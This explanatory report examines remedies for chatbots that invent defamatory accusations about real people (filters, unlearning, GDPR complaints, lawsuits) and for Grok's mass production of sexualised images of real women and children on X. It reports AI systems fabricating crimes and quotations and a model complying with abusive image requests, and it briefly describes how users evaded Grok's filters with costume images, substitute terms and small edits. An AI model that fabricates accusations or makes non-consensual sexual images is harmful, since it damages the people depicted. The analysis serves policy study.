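The crudest filter blocks a name. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely said he went to prison in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Blocking his name kept ChatGPT from repeating the false story, but also from telling the true one or answering questions about any other Brian Hood.

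Suppose 1,000 people a month ask a chatbot about a name that several people share. Of these, 100 mean the complainant, and 20 of those 100 get an answer that falsely accuses the complainant. Blocking the name prevents the 20 false answers, but also 980 harmless ones.

A narrower filter could look for the accusation instead, for example by using a second model to check whether an answer links this particular man to bribery. The chatbot could then still discuss the rest of his life and other people with his name. However, the filter would have to recognise every wording of the accusation in every language. It might also block accurate reports that a chatbot had falsely accused him.

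A company also has to put the filter on every product that uses the model. According to a lawsuit later filed by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, Meta stopped its chatbot from giving written answers about him after he complained in 2024, but its voice feature kept producing the false claims. Some models can be downloaded, and the company cannot control those copies. In November 2025 Google withdrew its Gemma model from a website for developers after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had produced a false rape accusation against her, but anyone who had already downloaded Gemma could keep using it.

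### Correcting the sources, or the model

Some chatbots search the web and summarise what they find. If a false answer comes from a false page, correcting the page may fix the answer, but often the pages are accurate. Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft because Bing's AI search had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Each man's record may have been correct, and the error came from combining them. The court sent the case to private arbitration in October 2024. Microsoft's Copilot also described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as guilty of crimes he had covered. Correcting his articles would not have helped, because they contained no mistake.

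Instead of relying on a filter, a company can change the model itself by retraining it without certain documents. But training a large model takes months and a great deal of money, and leaving out documents does little if none of them contained the accusation. Developers can also try "unlearning", which is further training meant to make a model less likely to produce particular information. This is much cheaper than retraining from scratch, but it can damage related knowledge, such as true facts about the same person. Researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned information by rewording questions, training the model a little more, or compressing it. Unlearning may reduce how often a false statement appears, but nobody can yet guarantee that it will never reappear.

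### The European right to correct personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. They do not have to prove that the company was careless or that anyone believed the error. The company normally has a month to respond, and a regulator can order it to comply or fine it up to 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue. In principle, this suits a victim who wants a correction and cannot afford a lawsuit.

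noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, has tried to use this right against OpenAI. It complained to the Austrian regulator in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date in the model. It could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but that would block other information about the person too.

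The second complaint, filed with the Norwegian regulator in March 2025, was far more serious. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. By the time noyb complained, OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT, which no longer called Holmen a murderer, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

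No regulator appears to have published a decision on either complaint, more than two and a half years after the first and 20 months after the second. The chatbot's answers about Holmen improved because OpenAI updated its product, before any regulator had acted.

The law is unsettled on what a company would have to correct. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models do not store personal data, so people's data rights apply to a model's answers and not to the model itself. The EU's data protection regulators later said jointly that whether a model contains personal data varies from model to model. If Hamburg is right, a company may be able to comply by filtering the answers. But if a model does contain personal data, the company could have to correct the model itself, which it does not know how to do reliably.

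### Notice and blocking

In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh (2023) works out what American defamation law might require of AI companies. He starts from the view that Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for statements its own software produces.

The next obstacle is proving actual malice, because a company can know that its model sometimes invents things without anyone there knowing that a particular answer about R.R. is false. Suppose R.R. writes to the company and shows that the Reuters article does not exist. If the company can stop its model from repeating the statement and chooses not to, Volokh thinks a jury could find that it recklessly disregarded the truth. To avoid liability, companies would in practice need a "notice-and-blocking" system, in which they receive complaints about specific statements, check them, and stop their models from repeating the false ones.

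The threat of damages would back this remedy, much as a civil penalty backs removal under the Take It Down Act. Volokh compares it loosely to copyright's notice-and-takedown system, but blocking a statement is harder than deleting one. The company has to recognise a statement that the chatbot has not yet made and may word differently.

The company also has to decide which complaints to believe. A made-up quotation is a fairly easy case, because staff can look for the article it supposedly came from. But an actual fraudster could also complain that a true account is false, and people have already forged court orders to get accurate pages removed from Google's search results. A web page's author may notice the removal and object, but a blocked chatbot answer has no author to object, and users who never see the information have no reason to complain.

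Notice also comes too late for some victims. An employer may reject an applicant because of a chatbot's first false answer, before anyone has notified the AI company. Volokh therefore considers a second theory, negligence, which private individuals can often use.

### Negligent design

The second theory treats the chatbot like any other product. A car maker can be liable for a dangerous design if a reasonable alternative would have prevented an injury, and Volokh suggests applying the same test to software that produces false accusations.

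One possible precaution is to check that a quotation exists before showing it. *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a Volokh Conspiracy post in which Volokh serialised a draft of the article, adds others. For example, if a company cannot check quotations, its chatbot could omit the quotation marks, except in fiction, because readers take them to mean that the words are real. In many of Volokh's own tests, most of the quotations were wrong.

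A chatbot could also recheck any answer that accuses someone of misconduct. Volokh asked GPT-4 to name ten real American law professors who had been convicted of crimes. It named two, and described the first as having faced plagiarism allegations but no conviction. When he asked for more about the allegations, it replied that there had been none and apologised. Most users would not ask the second question, so Volokh suggests that the software should ask it automatically.

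Under Shavell's test, a company should add such a check if it costs less than the harm it prevents. If rechecking an answer costs a tenth of a cent, rechecking 10 million accusations a year costs $10,000. The recheck is worth that if it prevents more than ten false accusations that would each do $1,000 of harm, unless it also blocks many true statements.

Volokh also notes that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, about 100 pages long, discussed hate speech, self-harm and instructions for finding illegal content, but did not mention libel, defamation or reputation. Chatbots have improved a lot since these tests in 2023. Many now search the web before answering, but this has not solved the problem. Several of the later lawsuits concern Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results and link to their sources.

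### Too much liability, or too little?

Volokh gives the arguments against his own proposal in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*. A company would have to pay lawyers to defend against weak claims as well as strong ones. Juries might misunderstand the technical evidence and decide that even the best available design was unreasonable. Insurers might refuse to cover the risk, and new competitors, unlike large companies, could not bear it themselves.

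He also worries that a company afraid of juries could make its chatbot say less about real people, depriving users of true and useful information. A reporter can take extra care over a story about a private individual, but a chatbot may not be able to tell private people from public figures, so its developer might make it cautious about both. In early 2024, Google's Gemini was refusing to answer questions about elections and candidates, according to Columbia Journalism Review, though concern about defamation may not have been one of the reasons.

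Volokh takes these objections seriously but does not find them decisive. Car and drug makers face similar costs and juries, and American law still generally makes them pay for negligent designs. But he accepts that reputation might deserve less protection than physical safety, and that courts or Congress could limit negligence claims.

John Goldberg, a law professor at Harvard, reviewed the article for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent work. He finds most of it persuasive but worries more about too little liability than too much. Someone who can prove that an employer rejected them because of a chatbot's false answer has a strong claim, but someone who only hears from a friend that a chatbot calls them a criminal will struggle, because they don't know who else has seen the answer or how it harmed them. A disclaimer telling users to check the answer could make judges and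 jurors doubt that anyone relied on the statement, though it does not defeat a claim outright.

Goldberg also expects politics to favour AI companies. A slight threat of liability in 1995 was enough to get Congress to pass Section 230, and a few large verdicts against AI companies might lead to similar legal protection.

Goldberg's second claimant is probably the more common kind. In Becker's terms, the chance that a company pays for any one false answer is very small if most victims never learn of it and most of the others can't prove a loss. Blocking the answer would help this claimant more than a right to sue that they can't use. But Volokh's argument for blocking depends on companies fearing those lawsuits.

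### What claimants have obtained

By December 2025 companies had settled most American cases of this kind quietly or got them dismissed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025). The better-known claims have produced few corrections:

| Claim | Time from filing to latest reported step | Result for the claimant | Change in the output |
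|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Almost 2 years | Lost before trial | Not known |
| Starbuck v. Meta | About 3 months | Private settlement | Partial block before he sued, by his account |
| Wolf River v. Google | 10 months | Won the right to sue in state court | Fixed, according to Google |
| Starbuck v. Google | 9 months | Case can proceed | False answers continued after notice, by his account |
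| Keene v. Google | Over a year | Private apology; part of the case can proceed | False answers continued after notice, by his account |
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | Under 5 months | Injunction | Court ordered Google to stop |

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI in Georgia in June 2023 after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had embezzled money. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and neither believed nor published the claim. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors, so a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the claim as fact. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the answer would probably be false, and he had suffered no loss. Because he had never asked for a retraction, Georgia law also ruled out punitive damages. The case was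 weak, and the ruling gives little indication of how a court would treat someone whose customers did believe a chatbot.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says that customers cancelled contracts in late 2024 after Google's AI results included a false claim that the state attorney general had sued the company over its sales practices. One customer ended a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even though the chief executive explained that the claim was wrong, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). Wolf River puts its losses for 2024 alone at $24.7 million. Google has said that it fixed the problem quickly once it knew.

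Wolf River is probably a private figure, so it may need to prove only negligence, and it can point to specific lost sales. But a dispute over which court should hear the case took up much of its first ten months. Google tried to move it to federal court, and in January 2026 a judge sent it back to state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline. No judgment on the defamation claim itself has been reported since.

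Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over a chatbot's false statement that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He and Meta settled that August on unpublished terms, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he dropped the case.

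Starbuck's suit against Google is a closer test of Volokh's argument about notice. He first complained publicly in December 2023, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck then sent two letters to Google's legal department in the summer of 2025. His lawsuit concerns 22 statements, the first of which appeared two days after the second letter.

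In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). She reasoned that the letters might have identified the same false statements and reached the people responsible for Google's AI, who might then have done nothing. That would be evidence of actual malice. But she had not seen the letters, and at this stage Delaware law required only that Starbuck's account be possible. He will eventually need clear and convincing proof of what particular people at Google knew.

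The list of statements also shows that blocking a single sentence does little. The claim about the Capitol appears four times, so a successful block after the first would have stopped three of the 22. Nine others accuse Starbuck of sexual misconduct, but with different accusers and details. Others give him an invented ex-wife, a restraining order and a shooting. Blocking every accusation that he committed a crime would have caught most of the statements, but it would also have hidden any true accusation that might appear later.

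James Keene's complaint describes similar shifts. Keene says he worked undercover for the FBI, and the television series *Black Bird* shows him befriending a suspected serial killer in prison. In May 2025 Google's AI Overviews stated that Keene was serving a life sentence, and later that he had murdered three women, perhaps because the software confused the two men. He complained several times, and says that Google apologised privately for an "unknown error". Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegations that an Overview still stated in June 2026 that he was serving a life sentence, and that by September others described him as a drug "kingpin" and included a weapons conspiracy in his record. Google had not answered the new allegations by mid-October.

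The fastest result came from Germany. Two publishing companies in Munich obtained an injunction against Google on 28 May 2026, five weeks after the hearing, PPC Land reported. The case number shows that they filed in 2026. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this because an AI Overview was "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content", Connor reported for the broadcaster DW. According to Security Management, the court also held that free speech does not protect such statements because an algorithm produces them.

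The publishers did not have to prove that anyone at Google had been careless, because German law does not require fault for an injunction. They recovered 80 per cent of the legal costs, and Google risks fines of up to about $285,000 if it breaks the order. Google said in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*). The injunction covers specific false claims. German courts normally extend such an order to rewordings with the same core meaning, but if an AI Overview accuses the publishers of something new, they will probably have to bring another case.

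## AI tools that make new sexual images on request

Deleting one fake nude does not stop an image tool from making another, just as an injunction against one false answer does not stop a chatbot from producing a different one. The biggest test so far involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has an account on X, Musk's social network, where users can give it instructions in public posts. In late December 2025, xAI let users ask Grok to edit pictures there, and people began replying to photographs of women and children by asking Grok to undress them.

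The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) cites these figures to support a state law against such tools. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok had posted and scaled up the results. Its totals imply that about 13,000 images in the sample were sexualised and about 100 appeared to show children. Because the estimate for children rests on only about 100 images, sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 18,000 and 28,000. CCDH did not examine what users had asked for, so the 3 million also include pictures that people requested of themselves.

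### The first year

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | xAI adds image editing to Grok on X |
| Early January 2026 | X warns users against making illegal images with Grok |
| 5 January | Ofcom asks X to explain itself by 9 January |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation into X |
| By 15 January | X announces limits on editing pictures of real people |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens its own investigation |
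| 3 February | Britain's data protection regulator opens a case against X and xAI |
| 6 February | Creating or requesting a non-consensual intimate image becomes unlawful in Britain |
| July | xAI sues a Grok user, and later the state of Minnesota |
| 1 August | Minnesota's ban on nudification takes effect |
| 2 October | A federal appeals court puts Minnesota's ban on hold |
| 2 December | The European Union's ban on nudification tools takes effect |

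As of early December 2026, none of the investigations has led to a published decision against X or xAI. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) remains open, and Ofcom has not issued even a provisional finding. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed a fault that let some users see pornography without proving their age. It promised another update before the end of the year.

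The European Commission is examining whether X broke the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The case was also undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, urged the Commission to act. She also mentions private claims against xAI. One complaint accuses the company of failing to build "industry-standard guardrails", and a lawsuit reported in September alleges that it trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. No judgment in these cases appears to have been reported.

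### What Grok still made after the restrictions

X's January restrictions had gaps from the start. X said Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). But Sumsub (2026), an identity-checking company, noted that on 15 January people across Europe could reportedly still use it to put real people in bikinis. Reuters found that Grok would make sexualised images even when users told it the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

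The best measurement comes from *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, by Nicolò Fontana, Vahid Rahimzadeh and Savvas Zannettou of Delft University of Technology. They used ten accounts to collect Grok's latest public replies at random times of day from 19 February to 27 March 2026, starting at least five weeks after X announced its restrictions. They collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images in 50,041.

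An AI model then searched for conversations in which a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced one. It flagged 2,643. One researcher read them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of the image conversations. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding these lowers the share to 2.94 per cent. The researchers could not check whether anyone had consented, so they relied on how users described the person.

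CCDH's 65 per cent and the Delft team's 3 per cent cannot be compared to measure the effect of X's restrictions, because CCDH counted every sexualised image, while the Delft team counted only those where a user had explicitly asked Grok to sexualise a real person. The rate may still have fallen a lot, but nobody seems to have measured both periods in the same way. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom planned to use its own accounts to test Grok in February and March, but it does not appear to have published the results.

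Private individuals made up 22.7 per cent of the targets, slightly less than celebrities or people who make online content. The figure is rough because an AI model assigned the categories and was right in only 52 per cent of the cases the researchers checked. It often confused private individuals with content creators. The model was much better at judging gender presentation, and it classed about four-fifths of the targets as feminine.

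Many of the requests stopped short of nudity. In 60 per cent of the confirmed conversations the user wanted more revealing clothes, and in 54 per cent a sexualised outfit such as a bunny suit. Only 42 per cent involved a request to remove clothes or bare more of the body, and some of those were just for an unbuttoned shirt. A law limited to intimate parts and sexual acts would therefore not cover a large share of what the study counted.

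### Asking, making and posting in one step

Before Grok, someone who wanted to publish a fake nude had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the picture in private and post it somewhere else. The Aledo boy went through all four steps. Fontana and colleagues point out that on X the four steps have become one. The photograph is often already on the platform, and Grok posts the finished picture in a public reply.

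This leaves no time for someone to change his mind or for a platform to check the upload. It also gives a notice system much more work. CCDH estimated that Grok was producing about 270,000 sexualised images a day. If victims found each one after a day and X then took the full 48 hours that American law now allows to remove it, about 820,000 would be online at any time. Even if only one in ten was non-consensual, X would have to process 27,000 valid complaints a day. Hash sharing would not help, because each image is new.

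In some ways a victim is better off when X's chatbot makes the image than when an anonymous app does. The picture may appear under her own post, where she will probably see it soon, and anyone can see which account asked for it. X also has the request, the original photograph and the result on its systems. The usual reason for waiting for a notice, that a platform cannot know what millions of users are uploading, is much weaker when the platform's own chatbot has just made the image.

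### What each response achieved

Removal seems to have been slow and incomplete. CCDH reported that on 15 January, a week after the period it had sampled, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still up on X, though any platform should remove such images first. The Delft study allows a rough check on the later period. The researchers could not retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations, because users had deleted them, X had removed them or something else had gone wrong. Even if all of these were abusive images that X had removed, the 1,526 confirmed cases that remained would be more than half of the combined total. The Take It Down Act's removal duty did not yet apply in either period.

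X's action against users began in early January, when its safety account warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would be treated like people who uploaded it, as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Six weeks later, the Delft researchers were still finding new cases every day. But their data suggest that X could have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45 per cent, by suspending each user after the first case in the sample, provided none came back under a new name. The cases came from only 839 users, and the nine most active were responsible for a fifth of them.

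In July xAI went further and sued a user over sexualised deepfakes. It has since sued others for allegedly getting around Grok's technical blocks to make sexual images of people without their consent, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). No outcome appears to have been reported. The lawsuits may frighten some users, and xAI has far more money to bring them than a victim does. They also support xAI's position that people who misuse its product are at fault. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* had already criticised X for blaming users' prompts.

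Pressure on the company produced the quickest change. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January, and X had announced its new limits by 15 January. No regulator had fined X over Grok by then, or has since, so X was reacting at most to the prospect of punishment. Other governments and the press were also putting pressure on X, and Apple had reportedly threatened to remove Grok from its app store, so it is impossible to tell from this episode how much any one of them mattered. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, named X as an example of changed behaviour in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), but he may have been referring to promises X also made to Ofcom about hate and terrorist content.

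Only the changes to Grok itself could stop images before anyone saw them, and they worked partially. One reason is that a harmful request doesn't have to contain a forbidden word. In 28 per cent of the confirmed conversations, users asked for a particular costume, typically by attaching a picture of it and telling Grok to put it on the woman. Others asked for several small edits, such as a shorter hem and a different pose. Fontana and his co-authors cite an audit of 43 incidents in which users used substitute terms to evade the safeguards. A filter that checks only the latest message will miss such requests, but one that compares the finished picture with the original could catch many.

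### Putting the duty on the tool

Some lawmakers concluded that removing images and punishing users would never be enough, and that the first duty should fall on whoever provides the tool. The provider would have to prevent the tool from making these images, no matter who asks and even if nobody complains. In the identity used earlier, this reduces the number of wrongs, as deterrence does, but without having to deter each user individually.

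It also covers images that nobody publishes. The Next Web (2026) reports that Minnesota's law followed a case in which a man used social media photographs to make sexual images of more than 80 women he knew. If such a man keeps the images on his own computer, no platform has anything to remove.

Older laws left a gap that a duty of this kind could fill. Fortune (2026) reports that American state laws have mostly penalised the people who use the tools. Texas went a little further in 2025 by making the owner of a website or app liable for damages if the owner knew the person in the image had not consented, or if the owner failed to take the image down promptly. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could investigate X but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app. The Online Safety Act covers material users share with one another or find through a search, which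 usually excludes a picture a chatbot makes for one person. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped to lead its work on the EU ban, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a similar "lacuna" in European law.

The EU filled this gap by amending the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) describes the two additions. One prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that produces lifelike images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in a sexual act, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms the starting date of 2 December.

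The ban applies to general image tools as well as apps built for undressing people. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that a provider may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or detection of abuse. Much will depend on what counts as adequate. The 3 per cent figure for Grok does not show whether its safeguards would pass, because it is a share of all image conversations, not of abusive requests. Granting 1,526 abusive requests would mean the safeguards failed most of the time if users made 2,000 such requests, but stopped more than 98 per cent if users made 100,000.

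Minnesota's law, which Reuters described as the first of its kind in the United States, has a different test:

| | European Union | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| What a provider must prevent | Realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity | Realistic images that show an intimate part the original photograph did not |
| Role of consent | Explicit consent makes the image lawful | Not mentioned in the main test |
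| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover | $500,000 for each violation |
| Position in early December 2026 | In force | On hold during xAI's appeal |

A company can apply Minnesota's test by comparing two pictures. The European test depends on whether the person in the photograph agreed, which is closer to the actual wrong, but an image tool cannot reliably determine that. Under either law, a cautious company may refuse every request to make a sexual image from a photograph, though neither test would cover most bikini pictures.

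Minnesota also bans advertising nudification tools and spends the penalties on services for victims. Victims can also sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Two maximum penalties would cost a company $1 million, as much as the filter in the earlier example costs for a year.

### The First Amendment challenge

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before Minnesota's law took effect. It accepts that the state has an interest in stopping these images, but argues that the law is "an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". American courts can strike down a law as overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of lawful expression along with the conduct it may properly forbid. They are also especially suspicious of laws that single out expression by its content. xAI adds that Grok's terms of service already prohibit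 nudifying people and that the tool has "rigorous protections" against it.

xAI's complaint mentioned harmless uses of its software, such as making a colouring page of a dinosaur. Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) replied that the ban does not apply to a tyrannosaurus. That is a fair answer to the example but not to the legal argument, which is stronger for an adult who wants a nude portrait of herself or an artist who makes a realistic nude of a politician as satire. The size of the penalty could widen the effect. If a harmless picture earns a company ten cents and an unlawful one could cost it $500,000, it has a reason to refuse any request with more than a 1 in 5 million chance of leading to a penalty.

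How much this matters depends on what people lose when a tool refuses. Someone who wants a nude portrait of herself can use a camera, but a woman whose colleague has nudified her picture cannot undo it. The state's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* stresses the harm done when tools comply, citing the "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material that it attributes to products like Grok.

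The courts have not yet resolved the dispute. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law. He found that the public interest strongly favoured the state, and that xAI, which sued almost three months after the law passed, would have sued sooner if it had really feared irreparable harm. Four weeks later the appeals court temporarily suspended the law in a one-sentence order. The court gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the judges think the law violates the First Amendment.

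### Enforcing the rules that already exist

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban as much as it needed to enforce the Digital Services Act. X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service, and none mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". According to documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. In her view, Grok was part of X's service or closely tied to it, so X should have assessed its risks before anything went wrong.

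Her argument works better for Grok on X than for other tools. A regulator that had read X's reports critically in 2025 might have asked about the chatbot and prevented much of the harm. But the rules she wants enforced apply to very large platforms, so they would not cover a small website where users privately make fake nude images of people.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the afternoon its new ban on AI nudification took effect, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The only one that had gone offline was governed by Estonian law. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the parliament who has been the target of deepfakes, compared the ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits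 worldwide in October, including more than 6 million from the EU.

Most site owners had ignored the date despite knowing it in advance, although one day is too short a time to judge a regulator. The Commission has started with companies that are easier to reach than anonymous site owners, formally asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudification tools from spreading through their services. If these companies removed the apps and advertisements, many casual users might never come across such a tool.

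### Models that anyone can download

Open models are harder to control than websites. Their developers publish the files, so anyone with a suitable computer can run the software, change it and remove its safeguards. Many such models are available on sharing sites such as Hugging Face. According to The Next Web, the research group AI Forensics audited small apps hosted there, known as Spaces, and found that only 3 per cent checked their own output. Hugging Face's rules forbid non-consensual sexual imagery, but the group found "virtually no safeguards" against tools that make it.

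A law can still target the apps hosted on Hugging Face, because the company can close them or require a filter. It can also stop a sharing site from offering models trained specifically to undress people. Neither step affects copies that people have already downloaded.

How much this weakens a duty on tools depends on how many people would switch. Suppose 90 per cent of sexual deepfakes come from services the law can reach, and effective safeguards lead 40 per cent of the people making them there to move to open models while the rest give up. The number of new images then falls by 54 per cent. If 90 per cent switch, it falls by only 9 per cent. Research on forums found little sign of people giving up, but the regulars there are unusually committed. A teenager who used Grok because it was easy to access may not install and configure a model to get the same picture.

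Someone who does install one follows the older sequence of making the picture in private and then having to post it before others can see it. Posting gives a platform the chance to remove the picture and the police an account to trace.
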